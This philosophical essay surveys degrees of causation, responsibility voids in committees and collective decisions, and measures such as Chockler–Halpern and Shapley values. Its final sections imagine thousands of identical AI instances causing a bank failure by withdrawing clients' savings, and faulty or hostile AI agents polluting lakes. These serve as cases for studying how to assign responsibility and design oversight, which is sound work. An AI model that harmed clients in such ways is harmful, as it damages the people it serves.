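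Kaiserman's formula doesn't settle how much redundant wrongdoers owe. If the negligence of any two of three people would have been enough to cause the loss, each person contributed 1/2 to every sufficient pair they belonged to. Charging each of them half would collect 150% of the loss. If one person's negligence would have been enough, each would owe the full amount, much as under the traditional rule. A court would have to average or rescale these figures to get shares that add up to the loss, and the principle of paying for one's contribution doesn't specify how.

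### Beans and cilantro

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio makes the most direct attack on degrees of causation. *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* summarises her longer article, *More of a Cause?* (2019), with an example from cooking. A dish contains black beans and cilantro. The beans make up much of the dish, but any other kind of bean would have done. There is much less cilantro, but no other herb would have given the dish its distinctive taste. Sartorio asks which contributed more overall, given that the beans came closer to being sufficient for the dish and the cilantro came closer to being necessary.

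Sartorio thinks that the two criteria are equally plausible and that we have no principled way to decide between them. If causation came in degrees, there would have to be an answer, so she concludes that it doesn't. In her view, to be a cause is to make some contribution alongside the other causes, and the appearance of degrees is an illusion, which she explains differently for different kinds of case. If she is right, civilians who contribute to an unjust war can't claim immunity from attack by arguing that they caused less of it than soldiers did.

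Demirtas objects that philosophers don't usually give up a concept because two accounts of it conflict. Utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about which acts are right, but few people conclude that rightness is an illusion. Sartorio told Demirtas that her own argument is more complex, because she is arguing that explaining the appearances away is the best solution to a puzzle. Whether she is right depends on how well the alternatives work. Beebee and Kaiserman propose accepting that responsibility may have more than one causal dimension. Then there may be no answer to which of two people is more responsible when each ranks higher on a different dimension.

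Illari and colleagues also think degrees of causation can be useful even if there is more than one way to measure them. Exercise can make an episode of low blood sugar more likely, earlier or more severe. A patient with diabetes can use any of these facts to prevent another episode without deciding which is the true degree of causation. However, Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

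Even if Sartorio's argument is sound, the measures still measure closeness to necessity or sufficiency. The argument causes trouble when we compare different cases, for example when we ask whether one of thirty lifters contributed less than one of three. It doesn't affect comparisons between identical agents in a single threshold case, because they are tied on both criteria.

### Cutting out the middleman

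Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, go further and argue that we don't need degrees of causation. (Helen Beebee also co-wrote the 2020 defence of Kaiserman's measure.) Their main target is an argument from practice for the view that causation comes in degrees. Its first premise is that it is reasonable to blame or charge one person more than another for the same outcome. Its second is that this is reasonable only if causation comes in degrees. They accept the first premise and reject the second.

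They borrow an example from Sartorio. Three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the lake, all of Y's evaporates, and only a drop of Z's remains. X is more culpable than Z, but we can say that X caused more pollution without saying that X was more of a cause of the pollution. Causation itself doesn't have to come in degrees just because the amount of the effect does.

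This works less well when the person who did the most damage is not the most culpable. Suppose one director loses a company a million dollars through routine carelessness, another loses it a hundred thousand through gross negligence, and the company goes bankrupt. If the second director seems more liable, we can explain this by the degree of negligence. Degrees of causation would not obviously help, since the first director lost more of the money. When two people together kill a third, we cannot compare amounts at all, because neither caused more of the death. But one of them may have done more of the planning, and we can refer to that directly.

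These examples suggest a general argument:

1. Suppose someone holds that X is more responsible than Y because X's act was more of a cause.
2. We can ask what made it more of a cause.
3. The answer has to mention some other graded fact, for instance that X's act made the outcome more probable or came closer to being necessary for it.
4. That fact can explain the difference in responsibility directly, so the degree of causation is a middleman that we can cut out.

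One might object that if causation is itself a matter of, say, counterfactual dependence, the same argument would let us do without causation too. Baron and colleagues reply that so far they have shown only that we can drop degrees of causation, not that we should. They think we should because no single underlying fact deserves to be called the degree of causation.

They illustrate this with imaginary contributions to their own paper. One author had the idea without which there might have been no paper, but did almost no work. Another put in most of the hours, on tasks that anyone could have done. A third wrote most of the words. The first came closest to being necessary, and the second perhaps came closest to being sufficient. The others might be most grateful to the first author and still think that she should do the revisions, because she did so little of the work. Different facts matter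 for different purposes, and calling one of them the degree of causation wrongly suggests that it matters more than the rest.

A pluralist could reply that there are several kinds of degree of causation, as Kaiserman has suggested. Baron and colleagues ask why all of them should count as degrees of *causation*. If causation is one thing, such as dependence, it's unclear why a measure of energy transfer should measure it. If each measure corresponds to its own kind of causation, there are far more kinds than the two that the philosopher Ned Hall has defended, dependence and production. This is a good argument against calling them all degrees of causation, but not against using several measures.

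We can't use the argument from amounts for redundant agents. A bank's failure doesn't divide into parts, so we can't say how much of it each withdrawal caused. We would have to use some other fact, such as how close each withdrawal came to being necessary, which the Chockler–Halpern degree measures. If we drop degrees of causation and base degrees of responsibility directly on such facts, the formulas stay the same, but anyone who uses one has to justify it by its purpose. This change weakens the case for Braham and van Hees's NESS shares more than for the other measures, because Braham and van Hees proposed the shares as degrees of causation.

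### Combining the rankings

A defender of degrees might try to combine the underlying facts into an overall score, as we do with blood pressure, cholesterol and lung function when we judge how healthy someone is. Baron and colleagues argue that this can't work either:

- A1: Overall degrees of causation must produce a single ranking of an outcome's causes, in which any two causes are comparable and the comparisons are transitive.
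- A2: Whether one cause is overall no less a cause than another depends on several underlying rankings, such as those for necessity and sufficiency.
- A3: No method of combining these rankings satisfies all the conditions that it should.
- A4: The overall comparison therefore does not express a single ranking.

It follows from A1 and A4 that there are no degrees of causation. The defence of A1 is that punishment depends on who is most responsible overall, so degrees that are meant to guide it must provide an overall ranking. A3 relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. Here the dimensions take the place of voters and the causes take the place of candidates. If there are at least three causes, no method can meet all four of these conditions:

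- It works for any combination of underlying rankings.
- If one cause ranks above another on every dimension, it also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two causes depends only on how those two compare on each dimension, not on any third cause.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

Baron and colleagues regard the second condition as almost a platitude. To defend the third, they ask whether the ranking of two directors as causes of a bankruptcy could plausibly depend on how much money some other director lost. If the fourth failed, one dimension would decide the ranking, and the degree of causation would just be the degree along that dimension. The first is more demanding, but the theorem still holds under some restrictions, and any combination the method couldn't handle would be a case without an overall ranking. They think the most natural response is to accept that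 some pairs of causes are not comparable. But then degrees of causation could not be used to assign responsibility in the way their defenders want.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use nothing but the order of the candidates on each dimension. Closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency can have numerical values on fixed scales, for example as probabilities. An average that gives 60% of the weight to sufficiency and 40% to necessity ranks any set of causes and meets the other three conditions, as Baron and colleagues word them. Justifying those weights is much harder, which returns us to Sartorio's complaint that there is no principled way to decide.

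They also consider the worry that the theorem would make "more responsible" incoherent too. They reply that there are many kinds of responsibility, including legal, moral and fiduciary, and that we don't generally combine them. This fits poorly with A1, which relies on the idea of being most responsible overall. Even legal responsibility alone depends on several things, such as negligence and the size of the loss, so the same problem would arise there. If courts can cope with that, we may be able to tolerate an incomplete ranking of causes as well.

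Baron and colleagues would accept that causation comes in degrees if the best theory of causation implied it, but they don't think that counts in the theory's favour. They don't claim to refute every theory with this implication.

### Responsibility without shares

Even if contributions come in degrees, responsibility may not divide among the contributors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit criticised what he called the share-of-the-total view, on which each contributor's part in a group's achievement is an equal share of it. Suppose it takes four people to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to replace any of them. If you are one of the four, your share is 25 lives, so on this view you should stay even if you could save ten other people by yourself. But if you left, the fifth person would step in, and all 110 would live. Now suppose there is no fifth person and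 you could save 50 others by yourself. On this view you should leave, because 50 is more than 25, but then the hundred miners would die.

In both cases, the question to ask is what difference your own choice would make. That question is not enough when two people shoot a victim simultaneously and either shot alone would have killed, since neither shooter made a difference. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. He defines the group who together harm someone as the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders, whose acting differently would have added nothing.

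In a threshold case, the size of this group determines the Chockler–Halpern degree. There is only one smallest group if a single agent would have been enough to cause the outcome. Otherwise there are several, and we have to include everyone who belongs to at least one. Parfit, though, uses the group to explain why each member acted wrongly, and does not divide anything by its size. Like the case of the seven coast guards, his rescue examples count against using shares to decide what to do, but they don't count against using shares to split a bill afterwards.

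Michael Zimmerman, in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), argues that each of several participants in a wrong can be fully responsible for it, however many there are, because being fully responsible does not mean being solely responsible. Demirtas reports that Zimmerman also thinks we should avoid saying that people cause an outcome to varying extents. Zimmerman's view fits the case of the two arsonists, in which one arsonist's guilt should not depend on whether a person or lightning started the other fire.

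Zimmerman's view conflicts with the common reaction to the hundred assassins. It also implies that one of three lifters is as responsible as one of thirty, unless they differ in something like knowledge or intention. A causal measure would then only have to separate contributors from bystanders, which it could do by giving bystanders zero and contributors any number above zero.

The view that everyone is fully responsible is easier to accept for blame than for money. A thousand people may each deserve full blame for a $1,000 loss, but the victim should not receive a million dollars. Joint and several liability avoids this because the victim can collect the loss only once. If one of the thousand pays, that person can often claim contributions from the others, so they still need a rule for dividing the cost. They could each owe 1/n, or a share based on Shapley values if their parts were unequal,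 even if each was fully responsible.

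## Many hands, and collective decisions for which no one is responsible

On Zimmerman's view, a thousand people who together cause a harm can all be fully responsible for it. Other collective harms seem to leave nobody responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to tell who is responsible for the results. The philosopher Philip Pettit later argued that there is also a "problem of no hands", in which a group makes a decision and there is no responsible member to find. Such a case is a responsibility void, an outcome of several people's actions for which none of them is individually responsible. (As Duijf notes in *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022), philosophers worry about voids in connection with AI systems as well as committees.)

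Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that we can trace much more individual responsibility in large organisations than people usually suppose, if we reject some familiar excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true of officials, because one can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first official, it also excuses each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore relaxes the but-for test, so that an act is also a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. The NESS test covers both the two fires and the three lifters, since each fire was sufficient by itself and each lifter was a necessary element of a sufficient pair. Thompson's test, read literally, covers only the fires, because no lifter's act is sufficient and so there is no other sufficient act to remove.

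Better causal tests make the problem of many hands smaller, but Thompson doesn't think they remove it. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, we may find everyone who made a mistake and blame each of them appropriately, yet the damage may still seem out of proportion to all their mistakes combined.

### The hiring committee

The standard example of a responsibility void is the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on separate questions lead to a conclusion that a majority rejects. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a three-member committee deciding whether to interview a candidate for an academic job. The members vote on three criteria, and the committee invites the candidate if each criterion gets a majority.

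| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is she a good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is she a good teacher? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will she do her administrative duties? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we invite her? | No | No | No | No |

A three-member committee can invite a candidate whom all three members would have turned down, because each criterion passes by two votes to one and each member votes against a different one. If the invitation was a mistake, who is responsible for it? In a similar example from Pettit, three employees vote in the same pattern on whether a workplace danger is serious, whether a safety device would work and whether the pay cut to fund it is bearable, so the pay cut goes through. When the families of the worse-off workers complain, each of the three can truthfully reply that they opposed it. Pettit concludes that the families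 can blame only the group.

Overdetermination does not explain this void, because each criterion passed with exactly the votes it needed, so every "yes" was critical. If A had voted against the candidate's teaching, for example, only C would have supported it and the committee would not have invited her. All three members pass the but-for test, and each has a Chockler–Halpern degree of 1. If none of them is responsible, the reason cannot be that they made no causal contribution.

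### Three conditions for responsibility

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, set out what else it takes. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- Agency: the person chose autonomously. Someone who makes a mess while sleepwalking did not.
- Causal relevance: the person's conduct was a cause of the outcome by the NESS test.
- Avoidance: the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

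The avoidance condition is the one that matters most for voids. To apply it, Braham and van Hees consider every combination of actions that the others might plausibly have taken. They count those in which a given choice would not have made the person a cause of the outcome, and call this number the choice's avoidance potential. The condition holds if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than what the person did. A driver who gives up his car to an armed hijacker contributes to the bank robbery in which the hijacker then uses it, but risking his life was not a reasonable alternative. (It is easier to say what a voter or a driver could have done instead than to say this of an AI instance.)

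The condition requires that people could have avoided contributing to the outcome, not that they could have prevented it, so it suits overdetermined harms. Suppose two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death, so he is responsible.

Braham and van Hees apply the same reasoning to herders who ruin a common pasture by each grazing as many animals as they profitably can. A herder is a cause if he belongs to some group whose animals are enough to ruin the pasture but would not be enough without his. If each herder could reasonably have kept a herd small enough not to be a cause, they are all responsible. The proof assumes that such a herd size exists and that a herder could live on it, but keeping so few animals may be a large sacrifice.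 Suppose 95 cows ruin the pasture and at least nine other herders bring ten each. A herder who brings only five is still a cause, because his five and nine full herds make exactly 95. To avoid being a cause, he could bring at most four.

### Is it reasonable to vote against one's own opinion?

Each member of the hiring committee could have voted "no" on all three criteria and so been certain not to contribute to the invitation, but this meant voting against their own opinions. Braham and van Hees therefore reply that Pettit's conclusion depends on an assumption he doesn't defend. If insincere voting is never a reasonable alternative, the avoidance condition fails for all three members and there is a void. If it is always reasonable, all three are responsible.

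They don't think one answer fits every committee. When people disagree about values or interests, strategic voting is common and often acceptable, as when someone supports a second choice who has a better chance of winning. It is harder to demand strategic voting of experts whom an organisation has appointed to give their honest judgement. Another reply, which they credit to Frank Hindriks, is that voting for what is true is always a reasonable option, whatever one believes. If the candidate was a bad teacher, A and C could have said so, and we can hold them accountable for their error.

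In later work, Braham and van Hees call Pettit's case a normative void, because a moral rule against insincere voting produces it. They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone has a justified but false belief about what the others might do, and so reasonably thinks that no other choice would be less likely to contribute to the outcome. They consider both kinds of void rare in committees.

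### Which procedures can produce a void?

Duijf and Van De Putte accept the reply to Pettit and ask whether voids can still arise when members may vote however they like. They study procedures in which at least three people vote "yes" or "no" on a list of criteria. The group's answer on each criterion is "yes" if enough members vote for it, and a fixed rule turns the group's answers into a decision. The threshold for each criterion is at least two votes but less than the whole group, so no member can settle a criterion alone.

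They assume that members know the procedure but have no idea how the others will vote, not even which votes are more likely. One ballot is then better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision in every case where the other would, and in at least one case where the other would not. A member is responsible for the decision if they could have cast a better ballot for avoiding it.

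In the hiring committee, voting "no" on everything is the best ballot for avoiding an invitation. The committee can invite the candidate only if at least two members vote "yes" on something, so at least two members are responsible for every invitation. This holds even if all three members vote "yes" on everything. No member could then have changed the decision alone, but each could have cast a ballot that was better for avoiding the invitation.

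Their second example does produce a void. Three experts advise a government on a farm policy by voting on three questions:

- Will the policy create significant inequality among farmers?
- Will it produce a surplus of food?
- Does society need a surplus?

The government adopts the policy if the majority's answer on inequality is "no" and its answers on the other two questions match, because a surplus is good if society needs one and bad if it doesn't. Suppose all three experts answer that there will be no inequality, that there will be a surplus and that society doesn't need one. The government rejects the policy, which turns out to be a mistake.

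None of the experts could have done more to avoid the rejection, so none of them is responsible for it. Take one of them, and suppose the other two had both seen a need for a surplus but disagreed about whether the policy would produce one. Her "yes" on the surplus would have made the majority's answers match, and a "no" would have led to rejection. Now suppose neither of the others had expected a surplus and they had disagreed about the need for one. Her "no" on the need would have made the answers match, and a "yes" would have led to rejection. So changing either answer would have made things worse in some cases, and saying that there would be inequality could never have helped. The other two also did as well as they could.

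If each expert were equally likely to cast any of the eight possible ballots, this kind of void would occur one time in 16. All three experts would have to answer "no" on inequality (probability 1/8), and the majority's other two answers would have to differ from each other (probability 1/2). With five experts, it would occur one time in 64. Real experts look at the same evidence and tend to agree, so voids could be more common than this.

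### Why monotonic rules are safe

The farm policy's rule is unusual because a "yes" on the surplus sometimes counts in favour of the policy and sometimes against it. A rule is monotonic with respect to a decision if each criterion can count in only one direction. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a procedure with a monotonic rule cannot produce a void. With such a rule, the best ballot for avoiding the decision gives the unfavourable answer on every criterion that matters. If everyone cast this ballot, the group's answers on those criteria would all be unfavourable, and the group would not make the decision. So whenever the group does make it, at least one member must have cast a worse ballot and is responsible.

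Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary to ensure that someone is responsible for a collective decision. The exact condition is that a ballot must not lead to a decision when taken as the group's opinion if no other ballot is better for avoiding that decision. Some non-monotonic rules meet this condition, and a procedure can meet it for one decision but not for another. If the government adopts the farm policy, at least two experts must have denied that it would create inequality, and they are responsible because saying the opposite would have been better for avoiding adoption.

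An ordinary procedure can fail the condition. Suppose a hiring committee invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none, and discusses the rest. One more "yes" can move a candidate from rejection to discussion or from discussion to invitation. No ballot is therefore better than any other for avoiding a discussion, so nobody is ever responsible for one. This would matter more if a similar rule sent a patient for further tests or kept a prisoner in custody until the next review.

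Duijf and Van De Putte prove that no procedure that decides each criterion by simple majority can guarantee at least one responsible person but no more than a few. If such a procedure never leaves a decision without a responsible member, then a majority of the members are responsible for every decision it produces.

The results depend on the assumption that nobody can settle a criterion alone. Suppose there are two criteria, a single "yes" is enough for each, and the group adopts a proposal if its two answers match. The rule is not monotonic, but any member can guarantee adoption by voting "yes" twice. If the group rejects the proposal, every member could have guaranteed its adoption and didn't, so there is no void. It is also unclear how far the results hold if members have some idea of how the others will vote, as they usually do.

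### Voids that a causal measure cannot fill

Voids can also arise outside committees. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), imagine two friends who have agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. There are two equally likely places, each friend picks one, and they miss each other. Either would have prevented this by going to the other place, so both pass the but-for test. But neither had a choice that made missing each other less likely, so neither is responsible.

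Some coordination failures do serious harm. Braham and van Hees mention sharecropping in India, where, according to the economist Samuel Bowles, a failure to coordinate is one source of poverty.

The examples so far show two reasons why nobody may seem responsible for a harm. George and colleagues say there is a causal responsibility gap when a group is causally responsible but no individual is, and they distinguish this from voids in moral responsibility. The but-for test creates causal gaps when there is a surplus. A graded measure can fill these gaps, but not a void that arises because nobody had a better alternative.

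| Case | Passes the but-for test? | Chockler–Halpern degree | Had a better alternative? | Responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two snipers, either shot enough | No | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring committee, all vote "yes" on everything | No | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring committee, each rejects one criterion | Yes | 1 | Only by voting insincerely | Disputed |
| Farm policy, all three ballots the same | No | 1/2 | No | No |
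| Two friends who miss each other | Yes | 1 | No | No |

The farm policy has both features. Nobody could have changed the decision alone, so no expert counts as a cause under the but-for test. The Chockler–Halpern degree corrects this, because each expert becomes critical if one other expert changes a ballot. By symmetry, each expert's Shapley value is 1/3. These numbers correctly measure the experts' contributions, but it would be wrong to treat them as shares of blame.

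### Voids or fragmentation

If voids are undesirable, we might try to design institutions that never produce them. Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that this has a cost. They consider three properties of a way of making decisions:

- Completeness: there are no voids, so someone is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- Uniformity: everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.
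- Non-dictatorship: nobody can force every possible outcome alone.

When a procedure has three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, it can rule out voids (outcomes for which no one is responsible) only by allowing responsibility to fragment. Different people may then be responsible for different features of the same outcome.

Suppose a committee must appoint one of three economists. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie and is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, since voting for Charlie would have made this less likely. That member is not responsible for the appointment of a man, because voting for Alice was the best way to avoid it. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment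 of a man but not of a theorist, and only the chair is responsible for both.

This seems a fair description of what each member did, but Braham and van Hees see three drawbacks. It becomes hard to say who is more responsible overall, because we would have to compare the importance of a candidate's sex with that of the candidate's field. Members who had equal influence beforehand may end up with unequal responsibility. People may also be responsible for outcomes they strongly oppose.

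Their example of the third drawback is the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together got more votes there. Most Nader voters strongly preferred Gore to Bush and could have made a Bush victory less likely by voting for Gore, so they were responsible for it. To avoid that responsibility, they would have had to vote against their favourite candidate, which would have made them responsible for Nader's defeat. Under the NESS test, Gore's voters also contributed to Bush's victory, since they could have joined with Nader's voters to elect Nader. They were not responsible for it, because voting for Gore was the best way to avoid it, but a measure that counted only causal contribution would give them a share of the responsibility.

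The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where a simple majority vote has all three properties. It also treats every set of outcomes as a feature that someone must be responsible for, including trivial ones such as whether the new colleague is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that the proof doesn't need all of these features, but they leave open which it does need. The theorem also shows only that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, not that this happens often. Braham and van Hees conclude that we should generally accept fragmentation, because voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility after a corporate disaster.

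### Responsibility for the gap

Computer scientists often use a stricter version of the avoidance condition. They count an agent as responsible only if, at some point, the agent could have guaranteed that the outcome would not occur, whatever the others did. Even fewer people are responsible under this test than under the but-for test. In a secret ballot that ends 2–1, either member of the majority could have reversed the result by voting differently, but neither could have guaranteed a different result beforehand, so neither counts as responsible.

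Under this test, avoiding voids requires giving individuals a great deal of power. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a procedure for making a yes-or-no decision, in which everyone knows what has happened so far, has no void if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that however the process unfolds, it reaches a point where someone could secure either answer. In one example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean is responsible for the result either way, and the committee members never are. In another, the US president can order the launch of nuclear missiles, which then requires two officers to turn their keys simultaneously. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have stopped it. If there is no launch, nobody is responsible, because none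 of them could have guaranteed one.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) propose a way to hold individuals responsible without giving anyone so much power. Two factories, A and B, each store 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms in the river will kill the fish. If the factories decide simultaneously, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible if the fish die. This is true even if only one factory dumps its pollutant and is clearly the cause.

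It helps if the factories act in turn, with B deciding after it sees what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish will die whatever B does. A could not have guaranteed their survival either, since B might have dumped anyway, so there is still a gap. But A could have prevented the gap by holding back, because then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. Similarly, if nobody reviews a conference paper that the chair assigned to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is.

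With a third factory, there can also be a second-order gap, for which someone may be third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in a known order, and some combination of their actions would have been acceptable, then every bad outcome has someone responsible for it at order n or lower. Sometimes fewer orders are enough, but checking this is hard. Each additional order raises the problem's complexity by two levels in the polynomial hierarchy.

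The theorem closes the gap formally, but it assigns responsibility in a questionable way. If every factory can kill the fish by itself, only the first to dump is responsible. A factory that dumps afterwards has no responsibility of any order, even if the fish are still alive and both loads reach them together. The Chockler–Halpern degree for two such factories would be 1/2 each. And if the first of a thousand factories dumps, it has only thousandth-order responsibility, which is difficult to interpret as blame for killing fish. Jiang and Naumov see an advantage in naming one agent, because blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm lets its members shift the blame to one another. This advantage disappears when all the agents act at once, since nobody is then the first to dump.

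Another way to close a responsibility gap is to give one agent control of several decisions. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes three factories on three lakes, each of which must dump its pollutant into one of the two lakes it can reach. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die. When the factories decide in turn, the first two can make deaths unavoidable even though neither had the power to prevent them. If one company controls the last two factories, it can always save the fish, so it is responsible whenever any die. Putting the first two factories under one company does not close the gap, because the third can still choose a lake that already contains pollutant.

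Mohsen and Naumov then ask for more than one responsible agent, so that a single faulty or hostile one can't cause harm unless another also fails. In a larger version, six factories act in turn, and it takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another the last three. Either can spread its loads evenly over the three lakes, after which no lake can receive more than three, so both agents are responsible if fish die. In general, if some division of control makes at least k agents responsible for every harm, a division among exactly k agents can do so too, and an efficient algorithm finds one. This works because each agent gets enough power to prevent the harm alone, so it doesn't help when thousands of agents must each keep control of their own small decision.

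### Holding the group responsible

Pettit's solution is to hold the group itself responsible. Otherwise, he argues, people could organise themselves to profit from a harm while none of them has to answer for it. List, who has developed this view with Pettit, discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* in *Group Responsibility* (2019). The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, and an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it. Yet the courts found no individual responsible to an extent that matched the harm, and the law did not treat the company as capable of being responsible in its own right.

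List is careful not to argue that groups must be responsible because voids would otherwise be left unfilled. It could simply be an unfortunate fact that some harms have no responsible agent. If an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians leads to a stampede in a town centre, and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, it would be silly to blame the crowd. A group must first be the kind of thing that can bear responsibility, which in List's view means meeting the same three conditions as a person:

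- It can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them.
- It has the information it needs to judge those choices, or reasonable access to it.
- It has enough freedom and control over what it does.

List argues that a well-organised company, court or state can meet these conditions. It can have goals and beliefs of its own, in the sense that its procedures produce them and its actions follow from them, even when they differ from those of its members. For example, no member of the hiring committee shares its judgement that the candidate should come for an interview. A company can also change its safety rules in response to criticism, which a crowd of pedestrians cannot do.

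This remedy leaves out many of the cases in which overdetermination matters most. The herders have no common procedure for making decisions, and neither do the two snipers or the thousands of strangers who circulate images of the same victim. Any responsibility they bear must therefore be individual. But often each person in such a case could have avoided contributing, so there is no void in responsibility.

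When a group is responsible but its members are not, dividing its responsibility among them may also be a mistake. If we hold the farm committee responsible for rejecting the policy and then apply the Shapley value, each expert gets a third of the blame for something that none of them could have done more to avoid. Dividing a fine this way could still make sense if the experts had agreed in advance to share the committee's liabilities.

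Thompson objects to holding only organisations responsible, because fines and reforms fall on individuals in the end, and because blaming the organisation alone treats all its members alike, however much or little each did wrong. He thinks it matters little whether an organisation is really a moral agent, since we can fine it and condemn its behaviour either way. He would also hold individuals responsible for the organisation's design if they know its procedures are dangerous and have the power to change them but don't.

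Many people usually shape an organisation over many years, so looking for its past designers can lead back to the problem of many hands. Thompson therefore proposes appointing particular people to watch for structural faults and correct them, so that it is clear in advance whom to blame next time. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately refusing to assign individual blame, since reformers need to know which failures came from people and which from the system. The experts on the farm committee were blameless, but somebody chose a rule that allowed three careful answers to produce a bad decision for which no one was responsible. An overseer who knew of this flaw and left the rule in place would be responsible for the next such decision.

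## Applying the measures to thousands of AI instances

An overseer who investigates a harm done by thousands of identical AI instances first has to work out how much each contributed. In the bank example, suppose that 10,000 instances of one model all withdraw their clients' savings on the same morning, and that the bank fails if at least q of them withdraw.

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, accept the NESS test but object to turning it into shares. If three voters all vote "yes", each has a share of 1/3 whether the decision needs two votes or three, even though any one of them could have blocked it if it needed three. Their alternative measure divides the number of sufficient sets in which a voter is critical by the total number of sufficient sets, which gives each voter 1/2 if two votes are enough and 1 if all three are needed.

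The table shows each instance's responsibility at four thresholds. At the lowest, any single withdrawal would make the bank fail, and at the highest, the bank fails only if all 10,000 instances withdraw.

| Measure | q = 1 | q = 5,001 | q = 9,999 | q = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1/10,000 | 1/5,000 | 1/2 | 1 |
| NESS share | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
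| Shapley value | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Kaiserman's measure, within each sufficient set | 1 | 1/5,001 | 1/9,999 | 1/10,000 |
| Heitzig and Hiller's negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Felsenthal–Machover measure | 5 × 10⁻³⁰¹¹ | 0.0080 | 0.9998 | 1 |

(The row for negligence assumes that no instance can tell what the others will do.)

Any measure that divides a fixed total equally gives each instance 1/10,000, whatever the threshold. That is enough for splitting a bill, but it reflects only the number of instances. The but-for test shows only whether there was a surplus, and Kaiserman's measure depends on the threshold but not on how many instances acted. The Chockler–Halpern degree is easier to interpret. At a threshold of 5,001, a degree of 1/5,000 means that 5,000 instances would all have had to hold back to save the bank.

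The Felsenthal–Machover measure varies the most. It is the probability that an instance would be critical, given that the bank fails, on the assumption that every combination of withdrawals is equally likely, as if each instance had tossed a coin. If one withdrawal is enough, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty sets of instances are sufficient, and each instance is critical only in the set that contains no others. If it takes 9,999, there are 10,001 sufficient sets and each instance is critical in 9,999 of them. At a threshold of 7,500 the measure is about 1/2, because if random withdrawals reached 7,500, they would probably only just reach it. But all 10,000 instances actually withdrew, and 2,500 others would have had to hold back before any one of them became critical.

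Felsenthal and Machover call their measure a benchmark for cases in which we know nothing about how the voters are related. But copies of a model tend to act alike. Suppose instead that every number of withdrawals from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely, which makes it much more common for nearly all the instances to act together. The probability of being critical is then q/n times the Chockler–Halpern degree. At the four thresholds in the table, that is one in a hundred million, about 0.0001, about 0.5, and 1. If the copies always act alike, the probability is 0 at every threshold below 10,000, the same as the but-for result.

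The measure also depends on how we treat instances that did nothing. Suppose only 6,000 of the 10,000 withdraw, and the threshold is 5,001. We could count every sufficient set, including those with idle instances, or only those made up entirely of instances that withdrew. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that the choice depends on whether holding back is an act like any other or just the absence of one. Each withdrawing instance gets 0.008 if we include the idle ones and 0.67 if we don't. Its Chockler–Halpern degree is 1/1,000 either way.

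### Adding more copies

Now suppose there are 20,000 instances and all of them withdraw, while the thresholds stay the same.

| Measure, with 20,000 instances | q = 1 | q = 5,001 | q = 9,999 | q = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1/20,000 | 1/15,000 | 1/10,002 | 1/10,001 |
| NESS share and Shapley value | 1/20,000 | 1/20,000 | 1/20,000 | 1/20,000 |
| Felsenthal–Machover measure | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹³⁹ | 0.0055 | 0.0056 |

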